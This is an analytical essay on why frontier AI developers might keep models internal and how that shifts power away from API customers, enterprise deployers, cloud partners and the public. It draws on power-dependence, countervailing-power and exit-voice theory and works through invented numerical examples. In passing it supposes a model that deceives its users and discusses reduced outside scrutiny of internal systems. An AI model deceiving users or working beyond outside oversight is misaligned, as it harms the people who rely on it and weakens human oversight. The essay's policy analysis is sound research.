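# Internal-Only Use of Frontier AI Models and the Leverage of Customers, Deployers and Cloud Partners

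## What internal-only use means and whose power it affects

Internal-only use means that an AI developer uses a model itself, above all for research, and never sells access to it or does so only after a long time. The term mostly comes up for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and earn money by letting other people use them. A software firm can connect its program to a model and pay per request, an office worker can buy a subscription, and a cloud company can add the model to the services it already sells. These buyers have some power over the developer because it wants their continued business. But the developer can also use a model for its own research, where a model that writes code and runs experiments can help build the next one.

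On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate inside both companies about whether to deploy future frontier models only internally.

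### Internal and external deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...", and external deployment as making it available to anyone else. The definition is adapted from the International AI Safety Report, which counts both public release and release to private customers as external. A model that a developer supplies to a single bank under contract is therefore externally deployed, even if nobody else knows about it.

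*Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026), uses "internal deployment" as an umbrella term that covers both temporary exclusive access by the developer and exclusive access for the model's whole lifetime. Under this definition, internal deployment is an ordinary stage that many models pass through, and internal-only use is the special case in which a model stays there. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model in use inside a developer and the best model the public can use, measured in months or in ability.

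Definitions also differ on who counts as an insider. Pistillo cites a definition from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that can include a few outside experts with the company's permission, while Meta's safety framework includes only Meta personnel. The difference matters for regulation but much less for power, because an invited tester who pays nothing can't pressure the company by withholding payment.

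### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, a training program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and code and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Mills describes as trial and error with rewards: the model attempts a task, a test scores the attempt, and training favours whatever scored well. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Their own researchers often experiment with a version without this training. Stix and colleagues call such a version "helpful-only" because it complies with whatever the user asks. Developers do not release these versions to the public.

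Internal use begins before training has ended. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) that it had deployed several snapshots for provisional internal use during late training, and that use broadened over time. Pistillo found similar passages in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Staff may use the model for coding, legal or personnel work, or research on its successor. Developers learn some of what they know about a new model from this everyday use, and Stix and colleagues worry that they will find security and safety problems only after something has gone wrong.

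In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) lists the considerable extra work that releasing a model requires. The developer has to build interfaces for ordinary users and classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. It also has to set up secure installations with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model further in skills, such as slide design, that it doesn't need for its own research. A developer that wants only a research tool can skip nearly all of this.

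There is no technical reason for staff to get a model so long before customers do. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, with an exemption for alignment, security and safety work. Patel wants developers to deploy a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor.

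### The parties

Customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API) pay for its output according to how much they use. Their software sends requests to the model, which runs on someone else's machines. They never hold the model's weights, so the developer can change the model, the price or the terms, or cut off access.

Enterprise deployers buy the same access, or a finished product, and either build a service on it for their own customers or run it in their own operations. Cursor, a coding application, is the standard example. Its makers built it largely on Anthropic's models, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a programming tool of its own that competes with Cursor directly. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that Cursor, Anthropic and Microsoft hold roughly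 equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and more than 70% of it together. A deployer can thus be a large customer and a rival at once. (The EU's AI Act has its own definition of "deployer", and Pistillo warns that it does not match what companies and researchers mean by internal deployment.)

Cloud partners sell computing power to the developer, resell the developer's models to their own clients, or do both. As resellers, they reach organisations that already buy software and storage from them. THE Journal's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Deployment Options for Claude Desktop* (2026) describes organisations using Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Unlike resellers, who need a model to sell, suppliers of computing power can put pressure on a developer that has no customers.

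External deployment gives the public information as well as products to buy or use for free, and even people who have never paid for AI have a stake in that information. Stix and colleagues observe that people learn what an externally deployed system can do when it comes out or soon afterwards, but that nobody outside the developers can tell whether they assess their internal systems in the same way.

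### Five degrees of withholding

A developer has several options between selling a model to any customer and keeping it entirely in-house, and these options disadvantage different parties in different ways.

Delayed release is the mildest form of internal-only use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it kept back a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would not release it for months. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 is also a delayed release, if one takes the company at its word. Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until the misuse classifiers improve, and notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier the same month. Outsiders cannot distinguish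 a delay with no end date from a decision never to release.

Under limited release, the developer sells only to organisations it chooses. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, at five times the price of the strongest model then open to the public, according to the article *Release tension*. The article argues that restricted access moves power from the deployer back to the developer. Cursor appeals to firms partly because it lets them swap one developer's model for another's as cost and performance change, and that freedom is worth less when the best model is not among the choices. Mythos also shows that the degrees of restriction can overlap. In October Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, but some organisations could already buy it during part of that time.

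A developer can also sell finished products while keeping the underlying model to itself. Anthropic now sells both Claude Code and API access to Claude, which companies such as Cursor can use to build rival tools. If Anthropic sold only products, customers could still buy Claude Code, but Cursor could no longer build on the same model. Mills reports that some people see this kind of arrangement as a solution for the strongest models, with outsiders getting access through products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes a commercial version, in which a developer with a narrow lead uses its best model to build products that competitors cannot match with older technology.

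Developers can also sell a model with some of its abilities blocked. They often do this in a mild form, by restricting a released system's ability to run code, reach the internet or keep a lasting memory. Such limits affect power more when they target particular buyers. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic has throttled its models for work on rival AI development, officially to stop foreign adversaries and competing labs from improving their own technology, and that application developers fear basic features could be restricted too. The investor Martin Casado predicted in April 2026 that only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them, and that everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions, which are trained on a larger model's outputs to pick up some of its abilities. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so he has an interest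 in warning about this, but he is also well placed to see such a change early.

The last degree is no outside access at all. The company Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep every earlier system to itself. A developer can withhold a model and still publish what the model produces. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Readers of a proof learn something about the model behind it, but they aren't paying customers who could cancel.

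The table shows what leverage buyers and resellers still have under each course of action. It covers only the withheld model, since a developer may continue to sell its older ones.

| Degree of withholding | API customers and deployers | Cloud partner as reseller | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Get the model late | Sells it late | Gets it late |
| Limited release | Chosen organisations get it; their competitors may not | Sells to the chosen organisations, if the developer allows it | Gets no access |
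| Products but not the model | Can use the product; cannot build on the model | May resell the product | Can use products meant for it |
| Some abilities blocked | Get a weaker model; those that need the blocked abilities lose most | Sells the weaker model | Gets the weaker model |
| No outside access | Get nothing | Has nothing to sell | Sees published results at most |

The table has no column for cloud partners as suppliers, because none of these courses removes the developer's need for computing power. A developer that turns away every customer still has to run its model on chips, and if another company owns them, that company can still raise its price or refuse to renew the contract. Google, which runs its own data centres, is much less exposed to this pressure.

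### Two claims to test

Leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct by threatening a loss that the developer cannot easily make up for. Worries about internal-only use rest on two claims about leverage that people often conflate.

The first claim is that external deployment now constrains developers. On this view, they act differently than they would if they sold nothing, because they need outsiders' money and goodwill.

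There is evidence that customers complain and look elsewhere. In July 2026 Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, spent 20 minutes on television attacking the frontier developers. He said chief executives were telling him privately that they got "no value" from enterprise AI tools, and that the developers charged too much. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) links his remarks to a wider move by American companies to cheaper Chinese models. These complaints are about price and usefulness, however. A customer who leaves over price gives the developer a reason to charge less, but that does not mean the developer will test its internal models more carefully or slow its research.

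Stix and colleagues argue that developers have less reason to invest in safety and reliability for a model that only staff will see. Before a wide release, that investment protects the developer's reputation and makes the product more useful. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but they argue from incentives and do not measure the effect.

 

Customers also depend on developers. Will Wilson, who heads the code-debugging startup Antithesis, told Semafor in July 2026 that companies have to use the developers' products "to stay in the race", even though this means sending their intellectual property to a firm that might be trying to replace them. Their alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. The leverage a customer gets from threatening to leave therefore depends on how good the best model it could switch to is.

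*The second claim is that automated AI research could remove the constraint.* Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. Stix and colleagues imagine a developer going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and suggest that revenue from selling access "may quickly pale in comparison" with what the developer could gain by using its systems internally. If so, the developer could bear the loss of customers who threatened to leave.

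That forecast, made in April 2025, did not estimate either sum. Later events have made it less remote. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human intervention. He says, however, that AI cannot yet build its own successor.

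Claim two also requires more than valuable internal research. A developer can use a model for research while selling it, and somebody has to pay for the computing power that research uses. The constraint disappears only if the developer can do without its customers' money, either because the research soon brings in enough money to cover its costs or because investors or cloud partners will fund it in the meantime. If investors or cloud partners fund it, the power to say no passes to them.

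## Theory: how selling a model gives others power over its developer

When a developer sells a model, customers can stop paying for it. Outsiders who use the model learn what it can do and where it fails. Rivals, security teams and critics get the same tool as the developer's own staff. Cloud companies have another kind of power because they supply the chips.

### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power fits the money and the chips especially well. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship and objected to ranking people as more or less powerful, since someone who dominates one person may be subservient to another. In his notation, P_ab = D_ba, meaning that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A provides and falls with how easily B could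 get it elsewhere, allowing for the expense and difficulty of switching.

Emerson measured power by the amount of resistance it could overcome. A customer therefore has power over a developer to the extent that it could get the developer to do something it would otherwise resist. This power shows only when someone makes an unwelcome demand, so a lack of public disputes between developers and their customers is weak evidence that the customers have no power. A developer and a cloud partner that depend heavily on each other can each get large concessions from the other, because mutual dependence does not cancel out either side's power.

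According to Emerson, a weaker party can improve its position by wanting less of what the stronger party provides, finding another source of it, making the stronger party value the relationship more, or joining with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. Internal-only use reduces a developer's dependence on customers in the first two ways. A developer that cares more about research than about sales wants less of what customers provide, and investors are another source of money. This shift can happen without the developer intending it, as in Emerson's example of children at play, where a child who finds a second playmate slowly comes to dominate the first, whether or not either of them understands why.

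### Money

Customers cover part of a developer's bill for chips and staff. If they threaten to leave, the developer has to find the money elsewhere, spend less or give way to their demands.

Customers who threaten to leave have little power over a developer that can resell the computing capacity they use at close to the same price. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 a year, and customers who together pay 20 threaten to leave. If the developer can resell their capacity at 90% of the old price, it recovers 18 and loses 2. In Emerson's terms, the customers can overcome 2 units of resistance. If they demand extra tests that would cost the developer 5, it will let them leave.

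The developer can also use the freed capacity for its own research. Its loss is 20 minus the value of that research or the resale price, whichever is larger. Research worth 15 doesn't change the loss, because reselling the capacity brings in more. Research worth 19 cuts the loss to 1. If the research is worth 20 or more, the developer loses nothing and the threat gives the customers no leverage. Above 20, the developer would gain by dropping these customers even before they complained, unless a contract bound it or it needed the cash.

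This reasoning is weak because research results don't bring in cash to pay this year's bills. Suppose the same developer owes 90 a year for chips and salaries. With all its customers it takes in 100, which leaves 10 to spare. If it loses the customers who pay 20 and uses their capacity for research, it takes in 80 and is 10 short, however valuable the research is. The customers' threat to leave therefore gives them leverage unless an investor or lender covers the gap.

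Resale also requires other buyers. Suppose the developer's customers form five groups that pay 20 each. Any one group acting alone threatens a loss of 2. If all five leave together, nobody remains to buy the capacity, and the developer loses 100 minus the value its researchers can get from the chips. They would probably get less value per chip from all the chips than from the first fifth. The coordinated threat is therefore much larger than the five separate threats combined, which total 10.

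### Why customers rarely combine

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that strong sellers give rise to strong buyers. He called this "countervailing power" in a 1952 book, and *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints the chapter. His main commercial example was the large food chain. A manufacturer plans its production around a chain's orders, so the chain can get a lower price by leaving the manufacturer unsure of the next order. As a last resort, the chain can start making the product itself. His other example was trade unions. American steelworkers still had a twelve-hour day in the early 1920s, and in Galbraith's view the steel companies' power gave rise to the union.

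According to Galbraith, buyers have power over a seller only under three conditions. The seller must be earning extra profit from its market power, which buyers can take away. The buyers must be able to organise. Demand must also be scarce, because a seller with a queue of buyers has no reason to give in to any one of them. A developer with more demand than its chips can serve has such a queue, and in the example above it could resell the freed capacity at nearly the full price.

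Cursor and Microsoft are somewhat like the food chain, since they buy in bulk and can move their orders between developers or to a model of their own. Most API customers are more like the small house builders Galbraith described, who bought materials in small lots from powerful suppliers and had no say over the price. Galbraith also noted that car and oil companies had escaped pressure from retailers by taking control of distribution. Anthropic similarly reduces its dependence on Cursor by selling Claude Code directly to programmers. Economists still dispute how widely Galbraith's mechanism applies, partly because it is hard to model and partly because a big buyer may keep its discount instead of passing it on.

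Another economist, Albert Hirschman, wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the situation, which he called voice. Helper's *Exit-Voice Analysis of Supplier Relations* traces the idea of voice to Hirschman's thoughts on the declining Nigerian state railway. In his *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, exit generally requires no sacrifice unless the customer feels some loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. A firm that pays per request for a model will usually find it easier to try another model than to campaign for changes to the current one.

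Political scientists disagree about whether complaining ("voice") works for people who cannot leave ("exit"). *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a formal model in which a government listens only to citizens whom it needs and who could realistically leave. Its example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market and paid low taxes on invested capital even under Social Democratic governments. Schoppa replies in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people also organise when they have no way out, as when a government raises the price of water. He argues that people are worst placed when leaving is too hard to be a strong threat but still easy enough to keep them from organising.

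Schoppa was writing about citizens and public services, but many AI customers seem to be in this middle position. They have a handful of good suppliers and can switch if one disappoints them, so they have little reason to form a buyers' association. But none of them is large enough to hurt a supplier by leaving.

### What customers ask for

Even a powerful group of customers might not push a developer to be more careful, since customers have mostly complained about price and usefulness. Any harm from a developer's research with an unreleased model would fall on everybody, but a customer that switched developers in protest would bear the whole burden of switching.

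Exit is also a poor way to explain a grievance. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes Hirschman's remark that exit informs an organisation of its success or failure through "a set of statistics". A developer that loses a hundred customers can't tell from its sales figures whether they objected to its research or found a cheaper model, though it will usually be the latter. A developer short of chips may not even mind losing customers. Washington Monthly recalls Hirschman's point that monopolists are sometimes relieved when their critics leave.

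Switching also punishes a company only for faults that its competitors don't share. In Schoppa's example, three carmakers all build unsafe cars, so a buyer who moves from one to another achieves little. If every leading developer tests its internal models lightly, a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to Google doesn't punish any of them for it.

Customers can also push a developer to release sooner. Companies that want the strongest model will go to whichever developer releases it first, so a developer that fears losing them has a reason to shorten its tests. In the example above, customers worth 20 could just as well threaten to leave *unless* the next model comes out this month. Their spending gives them some power over the release date, and they are likely to use it to ask for an earlier one. This may still be a useful check, because earlier release shortens the time during which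 only the developer has the model. But arguments that treat this pressure as a source of restraint overstate the customers' role.

### Information

Far more people use a released model than any testing team could include. They try it on tasks the developer never thought of and publish the abilities and faults they find. Journalists, customers and legislators can then act on these findings. Stix and colleagues add that externally deployed systems are more likely to go through several phases of testing, some of it by experienced attackers, and to benefit from feedback from varied groups of users. The developer gets this help cheaply and would have to pay for a substitute if it kept the model internal.

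Anyone with access to the model has this power, including people who have never paid for it. But a published fault can force a developer to act only if someone the developer depends on responds to it, such as a customer who leaves or a legislator who writes a rule. A researcher who discovers that a model deceives its users has little effect if nobody like that cares.

The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, from mid-2026, argues that full public release is valuable for understanding what models can do and for making society aware of it. It also suggests, as a guess, that release to a few chosen partners misses most of these benefits. A small group of experts may find the most dangerous faults faster than a million ordinary users would. However, chosen partners depend on the developer for continued access. By Emerson's reasoning, this dependence gives the developer power over them,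 so they have a reason to soften what they report.

This check ends when a developer keeps a model in-house and publishes nothing about it. Outside inspection or mandatory reporting could replace part of it. Stix and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which companies tell the government about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security. This arrangement wouldn't depend on customers, but it would last only as long as the developer needed the government's help.

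### Shared capability

Release also narrows the gap between what a developer can do and what everyone else can do. If a model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, only the developer can use it for that before release. Afterwards, attackers can use it to search for vulnerabilities, and so can the companies that have to fix them. Competitors can use the model to write research code or distil it into a model of their own. Critics can check the developer's claims for themselves.

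These people limit the developer's power by giving others an alternative, which they can do without threatening the developer. If a competitor distils a released model into one that is nearly as good and much cheaper, the developer's customers have a better option. They depend on the developer less, so it has less power over them. The same holds for a government that would otherwise have to rely on one company for its computer security.

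The obvious objection is misuse, since release gives criminals access to the model as well as defenders. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers the risk of a catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos quite low, but accepts that later models may force a real choice between the risks of release and those of delay. It expects delay to reduce misuse in the near term but probably do harm in the long term, because society would face a sudden jump in AI capabilities without having practised on weaker models. Its assessment also depends on the type of threat. Biological weapons are likely harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but developers can train a model to refuse biological requests without hindering defenders much.

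According to the post, the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research elsewhere and shrinks the leading developer's lead. That same effect gives others power over the developer. Competitors who catch up by using a released model keep one company from getting far ahead, but they also bring more powerful systems closer for everyone. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether one is more afraid of a single company getting far ahead or of powerful systems arriving sooner. The post guesses that the benefits of release are larger, but it doesn't estimate either side.

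A developer can keep selling a model and still remove much of this check by blocking the abilities that matter most to its competitors, as Anthropic has begun to do for AI research. Outsiders can still study most of the model's behaviour, but competitors get less help in catching up.

### The comparison with oil states

A developer that no longer needs customers resembles a government that no longer needs taxpayers. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on income from a resource, usually oil. Drago and Laine (2025) apply this idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to pay for schools and courts, because productive citizens pay more tax, and citizens can make demands because the government needs their money. A government that lives on oil only needs to extract and export it. Drago and Laine expect governments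 and companies with AI that can replace workers to treat people as oil-funded governments do. They think the effect will be stronger than with oil, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out.

The original argument is about workers and citizens. Applied to a developer and its customers, it implies that a developer with income from elsewhere no longer has a reason to listen to its customers, which is close to what Emerson's theory predicts. The comparison does not hold in several other respects.

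A rentier state doesn't depend on its taxpayers because foreign buyers pay for its oil, but it does depend on those buyers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine call AI companies "the new rentiers" because they would collect a share of all economic activity by selling AI to firms and states. A developer that keeps its best model for research is more like a country that saves its oil for factories it hasn't finished building. Until the factories produce something, the country has to live on other sales or borrowed money.

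Resource income also doesn't determine how a ruler behaves. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers bought off their people with public services because they faced credible threats of revolt.

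Norway is another exception, with about 30% of state revenue from oil and one of the world's highest standards of living. Drago and Laine credit the democracy and capable bureaucracy it had before it found oil. A reader of the essays on LessWrong, an online forum, fairly objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove much about institutions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, but a comparison of two countries is still limited evidence.

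These exceptions suggest that an AI developer freed from one source of pressure may still face others. Just as a ruler who doesn't need taxes may still fear a revolt, a developer that doesn't need customers may still fear a regulator. But customers have no equivalent of a revolt, so once their money stops mattering to the developer, they have to act as voters or through the courts.

The comparison also fails because a government usually controls the oil under its own territory, while many AI developers run their models on chips that others own.

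### Supply

Internal use reduces a cloud partner's power as a reseller but can increase its power as a supplier. A developer that isn't selling its newest model has less need of a reseller. But if it uses its models to do research, it wants more chips, which gives the supplier more power if the developer can't easily get them elsewhere.

Suppose one cloud company brings in 30 of the invented developer's revenue of 100 as a reseller and also supplies half of its chips. While the developer sells its best model, the company can threaten it with a loss of up to 30, less whatever the developer could win back by selling directly. The developer then stops selling new models, and its sales through the company shrink to 10, so the company's threat as a reseller is worth at most 10. But suppose research on all the developer's chips has become worth 200. If half the chips produce half the value and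 the developer can't replace them, it would lose 100 if the company refused to supply them. The company has therefore gained far more power as a supplier than it lost as a reseller.

Refusal also costs the cloud company rent. How much it loses depends on whether other tenants want the chips. If chips are scarce, it can quickly rent them to someone else while the developer struggles to find a replacement. If they are plentiful, the developer can move and the cloud company is left with idle machines. Scarcity therefore reduces customers' leverage over the developer, because the developer can easily resell what they give up, and increases suppliers' leverage, because they can easily find another tenant.

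A cloud partner would not necessarily use its power to slow a developer down. It may prefer to charge a higher rent. If it owns shares in the developer, it profits when the research goes well and would lose money by stopping that research. It might also demand access to the withheld model in exchange for its chips. One more company would then have the model, but the public would know no more about it.

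A long contract can also limit a cloud company's power over a developer, because the company may be unable to refuse capacity until the contract ends. A developer with warning can look for another supplier, and the threat of refusal would be weaker still if several suppliers were interchangeable. But even Google, which has its own data centres, has to buy electricity and chip parts from others.

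## Theory: when a developer gains by not selling

A developer that keeps its best model in-house gives up what customers would have paid for it, so it needs a larger gain from somewhere else. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

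The sample is small, and the team found many of its interviewees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the vote is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The reasons people gave are more useful. Twelve mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, ten mentioned limited computing power, and six mentioned security or the spread of the technology. On the other side, ten mentioned financial pressure to sell.

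### Expensive researchers and scarce chips

AI researchers are scarce and very well paid. If a model can do part of their work, an hour of running it may be worth more to its developer than a bank or a law firm would pay for it. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) call the competitive advantages of automating scarce expertise "too valuable to forego".

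This is a good reason to use the model internally, but a developer can do that and still sell it. Withholding makes sense only if serving customers takes chips away from research, or if some customers would use the model against the developer.

Chips are scarce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough computing power for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. But a shortage also raises the price customers will pay, so research on the same chips has to be worth more to justify not selling.

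Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who worked with coding agents used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Suppose a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day and produces work worth that much. To be worth what customers would have paid, the agents have to raise the researcher's output by 15% at $600 a day and by 175% at $7,000 a day. The first chips a developer moves to research can easily be worth more than the lost sales, but later ones have to raise output by more to justify the move. That favours dividing the chips between research and customers over turning every customer away.

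Research may also run into limits that a better model doesn't remove. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that research teams already queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy, so an additional researcher, human or automated, speeds up research only by having better ideas than the average colleague. If that is right, the developer has a reason to buy more chips for experiments, and perhaps to serve fewer customers. It has much less reason to care whether those customers use its newest model or an older one.

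Cost can still keep the largest models off the market. Another of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to train a large model, find it uneconomical to sell, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The developer would then keep most of its sales while using its best model only internally.

### Keeping the model from rivals

A developer should refuse to sell to a competitor if it would lose more from the competitor's use of the model, for research or distillation, than the competitor would pay. Stix and colleagues think the loss could be enormous because the first company to build AI that is generally smarter than humans might gain an advantage nobody else could overcome. A company that believed this would have a strong reason to limit its competitors' access.

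They also cite the ordinary economics of AI to show that the leader may take the whole market. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. A company with high fixed costs and low running costs wins by serving as many customers as possible, so this evidence supports selling. The case for withholding has to rest on the value of being first.

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier refuses to sell an input to its competitors or sells it to them on worse terms. A standard objection, associated with the Chicago school, is that a supplier can often earn more by charging its competitors a high price. Suppose a competing coding tool would earn 10 with the developer's model, while the developer's own tool would earn 6 from the same customers. The developer could charge the competitor 9, leaving it with 1, and earn 3 more than by shutting it out.

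But the price may not cover the business the developer later loses. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Cursor, which learns which code changes its users prefer and trains its own models on that information. If this costs the developer 5 in future business, the sale is worth only 4, and the developer gains more by refusing to sell and earning 6 from its own tool. The developer could raise its price to 14 to cover the loss, but a competitor that earns 10 from the model wouldn't pay that.

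Foreclosure gives a developer a reason to turn away competitors, but most customers aren't competitors. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records won't train a better one. The developer can sell to the hospital and either refuse other AI companies or block the abilities those companies most want. Withholding the model from everyone makes sense only if the developer can't tell its buyers apart, or if competitors can get the outputs through ordinary accounts.

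Distillation makes this harder because a competitor needs only the model's outputs. Developers disagree about how much it threatens them. In a July 2026 podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would rather others didn't distil OpenAI's models, but that this wasn't among his ten biggest worries. He expected good cheap models to exist anyway and wanted OpenAI's to be the best and cheapest. This account comes from 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), a shortened Chinese translation of the interview.

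Security can also be a motive, although it mostly supports limited release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release, which gives a model to attackers and defenders at once, with an early release to defenders alone. During the early release, attackers have only the previous-generation model while defenders start protecting their systems. Defenders get this head start only if the developer gives them access.

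### How much of a lead withholding buys

Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation of how much automated research could speed up a developer. It uses algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They take an estimate that efficiency normally grows 3x a year, so that after one year a developer can match an old system with a third of the computing power. If efficiency starts at E₀ and grows by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is

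E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

They then imagine an AI system that triples the rate of progress, which they take to mean growth of 9x a year. To find how long a normal year's growth of 3x would take with this system, they solve 9ᵗ = 3. Since 3 is the square root of 9, t is 0.5 years, or six months.

"Triples" is a little misleading here. Normal growth is 3x a year, so growth of 9x fits two normal years of progress (3 × 3) into one, which means research is twice as fast. Research three times as fast would give 27x a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. The speed-up is an assumption in either case, and the calculation isn't evidence that any AI system can produce it.

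The calculation also covers only one company. To see what withholding adds, suppose a rival starts level with the developer. If the developer withholds its model, it grows 9x in a year while the rival grows 3x, so its lead is 9 ÷ 3 = 3x. If selling the model lifts the rival's growth to 5x, the lead is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8x. The rival would need another year to reach the developer's year-end level in the first case and about four months in the second. The table adds other cases. Apart from the 3x and 9x, the growth rates are invented.

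| Case | Developer's growth in a year | Rival's growth in a year | Developer's lead | How far behind the rival is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | 9x | 3x | 3x | 12 months |
| Developer sells | 9x | 5x | 1.8x | About 4 months |
| Developer sells and spends the income on chips | 15x | 5x | 3x | About 8 months |
| Developer withholds and can afford fewer chips | 5.4x | 3x | 1.8x | About 6 months |
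| Developer withholds, but the rival has a good model of its own | 9x | 5x | 1.8x | About 4 months |
| Developer withholds, but a shortage of experiments limits progress | 4x | 3x | 1.33x | About 3 months |

Revenue could change this result. If income from selling raises the developer's own growth from 9x to 15x, selling gives the same 3x lead as withholding. That is a large increase, and a developer with plenty of investors may not need the income. But if losing the income slows the developer's growth to 5.4x, withholding gives no larger lead than selling.

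How much withholding hurts a rival depends just as much on the rival's own models. If it already has a model that lifts it to 5x, it loses nothing when the developer refuses to sell. Withholding therefore does the most damage to competitors who are far behind, but the developer probably worries most about those who are close.

### Using the model to make something else

A developer can also use a withheld model to earn money outside AI research. Inventors have long had to choose between using an invention themselves and licensing it. A company that invents a better brake will usually earn more by licensing it to every carmaker than by starting a car company, because the carmakers already have factories and customers. Keeping the invention makes more sense if the inventor already sells the finished product, or if the invention loses its value once others have it.

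Kantrowitz applied similar reasoning to AI in Big Technology in July 2026. If one or two developers have a long lead, he argued, they should sell their models at a high markup, since customers have no comparable alternative. If several are roughly tied, competition drives down the price of the models, and the developers should sell products built on them. A developer may do best to keep its newest model for its own products only if it has a narrow lead. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position, but that withholding would probably destroy their income from selling API access.

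The plan depends on timing. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and needs four months to build a good accounting program with its new model. It then has two months before competitors can start building something similar. Two months of sales could be valuable for years if customers rarely change their accounting software, but if they switch easily, the developer has given up its API income for very little. The developer also has to know enough about accounting to make a better program than an accounting company would make with the same model.

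Kantrowitz expects a developer that is far ahead to sell, because it can charge a lot. Stix and colleagues, by contrast, expect the best models to go into internal research, which could extend the lead further. Who is right depends on whether the developer expects to earn more from today's customers or from the systems its model could help it build.

Financial trading offers a clearer case for keeping a model private. According to *How the AI Labs Make Profit*, the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm could earn 100 from an advantage, two firms would earn 50 between them, or 25 each. A developer that sold its model to one trading firm and kept using it to trade would earn 25 from its own trades and at most 25 from the sale, for a total of at most half what it could have earned alone.

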